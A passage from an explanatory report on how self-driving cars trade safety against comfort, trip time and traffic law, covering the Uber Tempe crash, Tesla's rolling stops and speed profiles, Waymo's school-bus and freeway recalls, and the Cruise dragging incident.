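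Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or by exceeding a jerk (rate of change of deceleration) of 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back from braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression, and told the board that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

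If the danger remained after that second and the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not avoid the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

In Tempe, the delay took up 1 of the last 1.2 seconds and about 19 of the last 22 metres. Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash, because under the jerk limit the brakes needed over a second to build up to 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have fallen to between 20 and 25 mph. The limits on braking therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

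The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies but did not alert them when the one-second delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. This operator was streaming a television show on a phone. They looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

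### What the board found and what others infer

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of the phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The board also found that withholding hard braking when a crash had become unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action could be technically reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. But it objected that Uber had combined this delay with withholding hard braking in unavoidable crashes, and had too few other safeguards.

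The claim that Uber had traded safety for a smoother ride comes from press reports and commentary, not from the board. Anand reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that Uber was already counting "bad experiences", such as braking too hard or jerking forcefully, in March 2017. The news site HITB, summarizing later Business Insider reporting, describes a November 2017 document that encouraged engineers to aim for no more than one bad experience per ride. Two days later, an email announced that Uber was turning off the car's ability to make emergency decisions by itself.

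Citing employees and internal documents, Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that the decision was partly meant to impress Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a planned demonstration ride. Templeton infers that the team made the ride smoother by having the car brake for fewer things. In Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi disputes the outlet's portrayal of the self-driving unit but admits that the company made mistakes.

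The inference is plausible, since a needless hard stop is a false alarm and unpleasant for a passenger, but it does not establish why Uber chose one second or 7 m/s². Templeton also points out that if the emergency braking had never worked reliably, it is misleading to say it was "disabled" when it was left off. A prototype can reasonably leave some emergencies to a human if the human is watching the road.

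Several causes had little or nothing to do with how Uber weighed comfort against safety:

- The prediction software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal.
- Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that this helped double the miles it could log with each pair of drivers.
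- Supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators at work, and the self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
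- The pedestrian crossed at night away from a crosswalk, possibly with judgement impaired by methamphetamine.
- Arizona did not require a safety review before companies tested such vehicles.

Marchant and Bazzi report in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that Uber quickly settled with the woman's relatives on undisclosed terms. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

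### How often cars brake needlessly

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber simulated the Tempe crash and found that new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the collision.

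According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that these changes had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. This suggests that better tracking can reduce missed hazards without adding needless stops, but the test was easy because Uber was driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait for better evidence before it brakes.

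The ride had been rough earlier. Anand reports that in one week of March 2017, Uber's cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on one Arizona route and 7 miles on another. The measure included anything that might startle a passenger, so not all of these were needless stops. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, the fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The board did not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking, and a car can also be hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

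Designers of driver-assistance systems face the same choice. Templeton explains that early emergency braking systems used radar that could not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or an overhead sign. A car that braked for every stationary object would have stopped under bridges, so designers made the systems ignore stationary objects. This avoided many false alarms, but the cars could then drive into a stopped vehicle without braking.

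Needless braking has remained a problem. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation after hundreds of complaints about Teslas braking unexpectedly with driver assistance switched on. It opened another in 2024 after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, later recalled its software to reduce unexpected hard braking. Reports like these confirm that needless braking can injure people, but they don't show how often it happens per mile or how many real hazards a less sensitive system would miss.

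### Quick decisions and accurate ones

Uber's one-second delay also illustrates a trade-off in computing. Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate?* that a vehicle's computer cannot make decisions both as quickly as possible and as accurately as possible.

The trade-off arises because a vehicle combines data from many sensors. One camera may detect a pedestrian who is not yet in another camera's view, and the computer needs time to reconcile their data. Cooper and Levy borrow a comparison with photographers who take several overlapping pictures of a sky full of moving birds. If they join the pictures hastily, they may count some birds twice, but if they take too long, the result may no longer be useful. Data from other vehicles or roadside cameras could make the vehicle's view more complete, but would also take more time to reconcile.

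Cooper and Levy suggest that the right balance depends on the surroundings, and they describe it as a "movable dial". On an empty country road, a car that detects a possible pedestrian far ahead may do best to take longer to make sure, but on a busy city street an extra half-second of checking could be catastrophic.

The distance to the object is a better guide than the type of road to how long the computer can check a hazard before braking. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If the object is 100 metres away, the computer has 2.5 seconds to check before the car must brake. If it is 60 metres away, the computer has half a second. Uber's system allowed a full second for checking in exactly the situations where the car had no time left. It could have braked while checking the hazard, but this would have caused more false alarms.

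Decision time also affects trip time, because a slower response lengthens the safe gap that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires. Faster computers can shorten response time without making the response less accurate, but engineers still have to choose when the car should stop checking and act.

Cooper and Levy want regulators to be able to inspect that choice, and vehicles to record enough data for investigators to distinguish it from a software bug or a hardware fault. From the Tempe records, investigators could tell that the braking delay was a design choice. The records contained no reports of a sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber had designed the car to hold back from braking.

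## Obeying traffic law against keeping moving

An autonomous car can usually obey traffic law and keep moving, but one that never breaks a rule will sometimes get stuck. A designer can treat legality as a limit, a penalty or a ranked rule. If it is a ranked rule, legality would normally rank below avoiding collisions and above trip time, so the car may break a law to prevent a crash but not to save time.

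### Matching traffic above the speed limit

Suppose the limit on a motorway is 110 km/h and most of the traffic is doing 120. Over 20 kilometres, matching the traffic saves about 55 seconds.

The main argument for matching the speed of traffic is safety, because a slower car makes others brake or change lanes to get past, and each of those manoeuvres carries some risk. But braking distance and crash energy rise with the square of speed, so both are 19 per cent higher at 120 than at 110. The limit also protects people outside the flow, such as a driver standing beside a broken-down car. And a large fleet helps set the speed it follows, so if most cars were matching one another, nobody would be choosing how fast traffic went.

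A penalty for speeding can lead a car to speed or to keep to the limit, depending on its size. Leaving crash risk aside, a penalty equal to 5.5 seconds of travel for each minute of speeding cancels out the time saved, and a higher penalty keeps the car at the limit. The training reward in CaRL penalises speeding much more steeply. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, driving 1 km/h over it covers 2 per cent more of the route per step but loses an eighth of the reward, so the penalty works almost like a hard constraint.

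If collision risk strictly outranks legality, the car must speed whenever matching the traffic is even slightly safer. Engineers are unlikely to know the difference in risk for a particular stretch of road. A risk threshold, like the one Wongpiromsarn proposed for rulebooks, avoids the problem. If the risk at both speeds is below the threshold, they count as equally safe and the car keeps to the limit. That seems the right default, since speeding saves less than a minute.

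### Crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, the line between the lanes is solid, and the oncoming lane is clear. If the car treats traffic law as a strict limit, it waits until the van's driver comes back, and so does the traffic behind it.

Traffic law often allows exceptions that road markings don't show. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A designer who writes the rule as "never cross a solid line" omits this exception, and adding it removes the conflict between obeying the law and keeping moving.

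Where the law has no exception, the objective can include a penalty for crossing the lane line. If the penalty equals two minutes of delay, the car waits behind a taxi that will leave in 30 seconds and passes a van that will stay for ten minutes, which seems reasonable. But it would also drive past a queue at a roadworks signal whenever it expected to wait more than two minutes. A ranking that puts "get past obstructions" above "keep to the lane", as Censi and colleagues' did, can avoid this if its definition of an obstruction excludes queuing traffic. The car then has to distinguish a parked van from the last car in a queue, and both from a school bus that is letting children off.

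The case for limiting when the car may cross a solid line is that oncoming drivers rely on the line. Road authorities tend to paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far ahead, which is also where the car's judgement that the oncoming lane is clear is least reliable.

### Edging into a crowded crossing

At a crossing where pedestrians have priority, the car has to wait for a gap. If people arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the car needs a gap of *g* seconds, its average wait in seconds is:

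wait = (e^(λ*g*) − λ*g* − 1) / λ

| Pedestrians a minute | Average wait for an 8-second gap | Average wait for a 5-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 30 | 99 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 60 | 50 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

A rule that adds a few seconds at a quiet crossing can therefore stop a car almost completely at a busy one. Creeping up to the edge of the crossing helps a great deal because the car then needs a shorter gap, and it is legal as long as the car keeps the crossing clear. It is harder to decide whether the car should move onto the crossing to make people stop.

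Human drivers edge forward when pedestrians are in their way, and the pedestrians usually let them through. A car that doesn't may hold up a bus carrying 40 people. But edging forward works because people are afraid of being hit, and it is hardest on those who cannot see the car or move out of its way quickly. A fleet that did it everywhere would take away much of the priority that the law gives pedestrians.

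Using a penalty is the riskiest choice here, because the penalty for waiting can build up until the car drives into the crowd, just as it can make a car drive into an obstacle on a blocked road. A limit or a ranking keeps the car waiting. Often the best answer is to take another road, since a route program that knows about the crossing can choose a detour of a few minutes instead of the wait.

In all three cases, a ranked rule that includes the law's own exceptions seems the best starting point. A weighted penalty for violations lets a company decide how much lawbreaking to accept to save a passenger time, even though other people bear much of the risk. For a few rules, such as stopping for a school bus, a limit is simpler to check and adds little travel time.

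### Finding the cause of a violation

A car can break a traffic law because its information about the scene is wrong, because its software lacks a rule for the situation, or because its objective gives something else higher priority. Engineers can tell these causes apart by replaying the incident in a simulator with a corrected description of the scene, including where other road users were about to go.

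- If the car now behaves lawfully, the cause was a perception error, or a prediction error if the car saw everything but misjudged what would happen next.
- If the car still breaks the law and nothing in its software counts against doing so, a rule is missing.
- If the car still breaks the law even though a rule against it applies, the objective is wrong, because it gives some other goal more weight or a higher priority.

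Engineers should also replay the incident with the misunderstanding left in place and the objective changed. If correcting the misunderstanding and changing the objective would each have prevented the violation on its own, the incident had two causes.

Outsiders seldom have the records needed to tell why a vehicle broke a traffic law, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand them. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to provide a timeline for each crash under investigation, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. It asked what the system had perceived, whether that was accurate, and what the system planned to do.

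### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is driver-assistance software. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to supervise it and remains legally responsible for the driving. In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" function, which let the car pass through an all-way stop (a junction where every driver must stop) without coming to a halt. Tesla listed the conditions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022):

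- The driver had switched the function on.
- The junction was an all-way stop, and every road into it had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph and had sufficient visibility.
- The car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop. InsideEVs reported that the "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles included rolling stops but "Chill" did not.

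There is a reasonable case for the function. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 metres. If rolling through saves two seconds, and a serious crash counts as much as 4 million minutes of trip time (the rate at which the fast and careful plans tie), rolling through is worthwhile if it adds less than a 1-in-120-million chance of a serious crash. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no collisions related to the function, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues".

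However, a clean record is weak evidence when the risk is that low. To be 95 per cent confident that the added risk was below 1 in 120 million, Tesla would have needed about 360 million rolling stops without a serious crash. That is roughly 6,700 for each of the 53,822 cars it recalled, or 15 a day for the life of the function. The conditions for a rolling stop also depended on what the car had detected, and a full stop gives the car and driver more time to detect someone they have missed.

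Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function. The next day it decided on a recall, which disabled the function through a software update. No replay is needed to establish that the rolling stops came from an objective Tesla had chosen, because the software stopped fully whenever a condition for a rolling stop was not met. The recall made stopping a limit, where before it had been a ranked rule with exceptions.

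### Speed profiles and "Mad Max"

A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of nearly 363,000 Teslas with Full Self-Driving Beta, partly because the software did not always follow speed limits. NHTSA had asked for the recall, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). But the agency did not stop drivers from choosing a speed above the limit. According to an earlier edition of Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers could set the percentage by which the car could exceed the limit when it needed to go faster.

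Tesla has since replaced that number with a choice of driving style. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, records that the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile, not the exact offset, and that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. The newer edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five profiles:

| Profile | How the car drives |
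|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to match the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

Sloth is the only profile that Tesla promises will stay below the speed limit. Standard resolves the motorway case above by matching the traffic. Like the research systems that let passengers change the weights, the profiles let someone inside the car choose a balance that also affects people outside it. With the old percentage setting, drivers at least knew how far above the limit they had allowed the car to go. With the profiles, Tesla's software decides how far, but the driver is still responsible for the speed.

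Tesla's Mad Max profile reached customers in mid-October 2025, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025). It is not available everywhere. The Driven lists only the other four profiles in the version Tesla released in Australia in June 2026.

Within days, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. It also said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA's response was much milder than its response to rolling stops, although both features let the car break a law on purpose. This may be because a driver can see the speed on the display and correct it at any time, whereas a rolling stop is over in a couple of seconds.

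NHTSA had already opened an inquiry into other violations on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in total. Most of the incidents involved running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The questions NHTSA sent Tesla that December covered signals, signs and lane markings but did not mention speeding or the speed profiles. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer the question about changes to its software, and Electrek reported in March 2026 that the inquiry was still running.

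The red-light incidents may have several causes. In some complaints, the car failed to detect or display the colour of the signal correctly, which suggests a perception error. In some of the crashes, the car appeared to stop fully and then drive into the junction while the light was still red, which could result from a misread signal or a faulty rule about when to set off. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software mishandled something about that location, since a general tendency to run red lights would not be concentrated at one junction.

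NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis, which have an automated driving system and so cannot rely on a supervising driver to correct their speed. The petitioner supplied three videos and reported no crashes. On 9 October 2026, the agency began reviewing the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to decide whether to open a full investigation.

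A Belgian road-safety group also found that Full Self-Driving exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels, and attempted illegal passes of cyclists (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). The limit shown on the car's screen would help explain the speeding. If the screen showed 50 in a 30 zone, the car had misread the limit. If it showed 30 and the car did 40, the car had read the limit correctly and its objective allowed it to go faster.

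### Waymo's assertive turn and the school buses

In late 2025, a Waymo product director told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars more assertive, and that it needed to do so to expand its service in San Francisco's crowded streets. Assertive driving can be lawful, as when a car takes its turn promptly at an all-way stop. Waymo attributed a series of violations involving school buses that autumn to a cause other than this change.

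American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the side of the bus) extended. In Georgia, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat drove around such a bus. According to School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing*, the car passed close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

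Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

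The replay test shows two causes here. One was a prediction error, because with a correct prediction the car would not have calculated that it was in the way and would have stayed where it was. The other was the order of priority, because the car would also have stayed if waiting for the bus had ranked above making room for it. The wrong order could have been in the software for a long time without any effect, since the two rules seldom conflicted until the new predictions made them do so. Waymo changed the order, which is the sturdier repair because it works whatever leads the car to calculate that it is blocking someone.

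None of this involves haste. The goal that overrode the law was courtesy to other vehicles, and Waymo's report does not mention trip time.

Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on. Its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. On 2 December its safety board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that school authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend its service, but the company declined because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

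### After the fix

Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the city's school district recorded another violation on 1 December. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026.

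An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. It then sent a human remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt.

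This was a perception error by a person. The car was following the right rule until it received a wrong description of the scene. Waymo could reduce the danger by having a second assistant check any answer that conflicts with what the car's sensors suggest. The check would add a few seconds to each such stop, which is worthwhile when children may be crossing.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

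The fix may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents came after it. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, while about 36 weeks of school followed before the query. If violations had fallen from three a week to one, there would have been 24 before the fix and 36 after it. However, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped then, most of the later ones fell within about 16 weeks of school, and the weekly rate over that period cannot have dropped by much more than half.

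NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes of the later incidents. At least one of them, the January case, was unrelated to the order of priority that Waymo had corrected. A remedy can therefore work as designed while cars still pass school buses for other reasons.

### Closed roads and police signals

Waymo recalled its vehicles several more times in 2026. In May, it reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

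Two further recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles each, apparently the entire fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and another for cars failing to stay stopped when police officers gave hand signals. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In a separate freeway incident, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

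The public accounts say much less about causes than Waymo's report on the school buses did:

| Failure | What the accounts establish | What a replay would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes | The car detected possible flooding and slowed | Whether it had no rule for stopping, or had one that another goal outweighed |
| Closed ramps and freeway lanes | The car entered a closed area | Whether it recognised the closure |
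| Police slowing traffic | The car tried to pass on the shoulder | Whether it recognised a police operation, and had a rule for one |
| Police hand signals | The car did not remain stopped | Whether it misread the signal, or understood it and moved anyway |

Only the flooding case is clear evidence against a perception failure, because the car had detected the hazard. The car that tried to overtake the police may have given too much weight to trip time, or it may have misclassified them as ordinary slow traffic, in which case even an objective that suits most roads would have led it to overtake. Either way, it should not have used the shoulder, and a replay could show whether the software prohibited that or only penalized it.

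California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, and that restriction is the recall's remedy for now. It prevents the violations whatever their cause, but it lengthens trips for passengers who would have taken the freeway.

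## When the trip cannot be completed safely

A car can refuse a trip before it sets out at little risk to anyone. Once it is in traffic, giving up means stopping somewhere, and some places are far more dangerous than others. A single give-up penalty, like the one in planning theory, is the same whether the car stops on a tram track or at the kerb.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a trip the minimal risk condition, a term used in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard best known for its levels of driving automation. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains it as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". A trip cannot be continued if, for example, the computer fails or a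 tyre goes flat, and should not be continued if the car could still drive but only at too great a risk. Because of the second case, the objective has to specify when to end the trip as well as where.

In January 2020 the British standards body BSI defined a minimal risk condition as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) required only a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, even though the term implies minimising it. A car stopped in the middle of a junction can meet the newer definition if stopping there is less likely to cause a crash than driving on. It can meet the definition even if it is blocking an ambulance, because the definition covers only crashes.

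Standards largely leave open where the vehicle should stop. According to a drafting note for UN rules on automated driving, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The note's examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. The standard ISO 23793-1 classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a stop, but according to ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*, it sets minimum requirements for only the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

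### Five ways to end or interrupt a trip

| Option | When it suits | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | The fault is minor and traffic is light | The fault gets worse; faster traffic comes up behind |
| Stop in the lane | The car can no longer steer or sense reliably | A rear-end crash; blocked traffic and emergency vehicles |
| Pull over | The car can still steer and sense what is beside it | Hitting a cyclist or someone close to the car on the way |
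| Ask for remote help | The car works but its software cannot settle what to do | A long wait in traffic; a wrong answer |
| End the ride elsewhere | The car works but cannot reach the destination | Leaving the passenger somewhere unsafe or far from help |

Remote help is also one way out of the frozen-robot problem, in which a crowd leaves the planner with no permissible path.

The best option depends on the fault and the road. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* compares a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, with a slow city shuttle whose forward lidar is damaged, which might halt at once. Cruise (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company, described five fault levels in an investigation report filed with California's utilities regulator. The more capability the car had lost, the sooner it stopped. At level 1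 it kept working until the end of the day, and at level 2 it finished its trip under stricter limits and went back for repair. At level 3 it pulled over. At level 4 it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and at level 5 it braked quickly in its lane.

Stopping in the lane can be very dangerous for people in the car and in the traffic behind it. Suppose traffic is moving at 20 metres a second, and a bend hides the stopped car until the next driver is 50 metres away. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 63 metres to stop, so they would hit the car at about 13 metres a second. The Cruise investigation cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would hit the car without having braked. If the car stopped 20 metres further along the road, where drivers could see it from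 70 metres away, the first driver could stop in time, but the second would need about 83 metres.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, which risked injuring her further. She survived with severe injuries.

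Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and Cruise withheld parts of the analysis from publication, but the sequence is clear:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
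| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Its traction control activates because her body is resisting its motion |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

The car had almost no chance of avoiding the first impact. It would have had to start braking the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Anticipating the danger earlier might have helped a little, but the software had checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other.

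Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Clearing the lane and misreading the impact

Cruise designed its cars to reduce danger and disruption after a collision, in many cases by pulling over out of traffic and in others by staying still. The software chose between the two based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

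The software located the impact from the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact. By then the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it began an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

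The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the location. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because of the wheel mismatch, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle.

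Cruise's software did not consistently classify the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not change the car's response, because the software treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person. The car drove on after hitting her because the impact appeared to be at the side.

The replay test for traffic violations helps separate the causes. The car would have made an emergency stop with the correct impact location, and would probably have stayed where it was with a correct map. Even with both errors, it would have stayed still under a rule that, after hitting something that might be a person, it must not move until someone has checked around and under it. Clearing the lane was a reasonable goal, since a car that has scraped a van should not block the road for an hour, but the objective was weak because it allowed the car to move based on one uncertain estimate.

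Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the software of 950 vehicles and states that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" in the October crash. Cruise described the remedy only as a change to its collision detection software, so the new version may have located impacts better or moved off after fewer of them. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but at that rate a fleet that drove the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had covered by mid-2026 would have about 3 to 27 such collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation after Cruise had stopped operating.

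Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It also agreed to a $1.5 million NHTSA penalty (Fortune, 2024), and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 (SFist, 2024).

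### Waymo's cars in the December 2025 power cut

The Cruise car moved when it should have stayed still, and two years later many Waymo cars in the same city made the opposite mistake.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent more confirmation requests than the assistants could handle. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

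At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to say how many of its cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove away by itself. Waymo staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

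At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours. The real total is probably higher, but at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The count of stops includes those in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many cars were waiting at dark signals.

Waymo dates the surge in requests to about 5 p.m. and suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, documents what some of the stops did:

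- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation fire had to move a Waymo car to let other crews through.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes.
- Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city had first sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area.
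- Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

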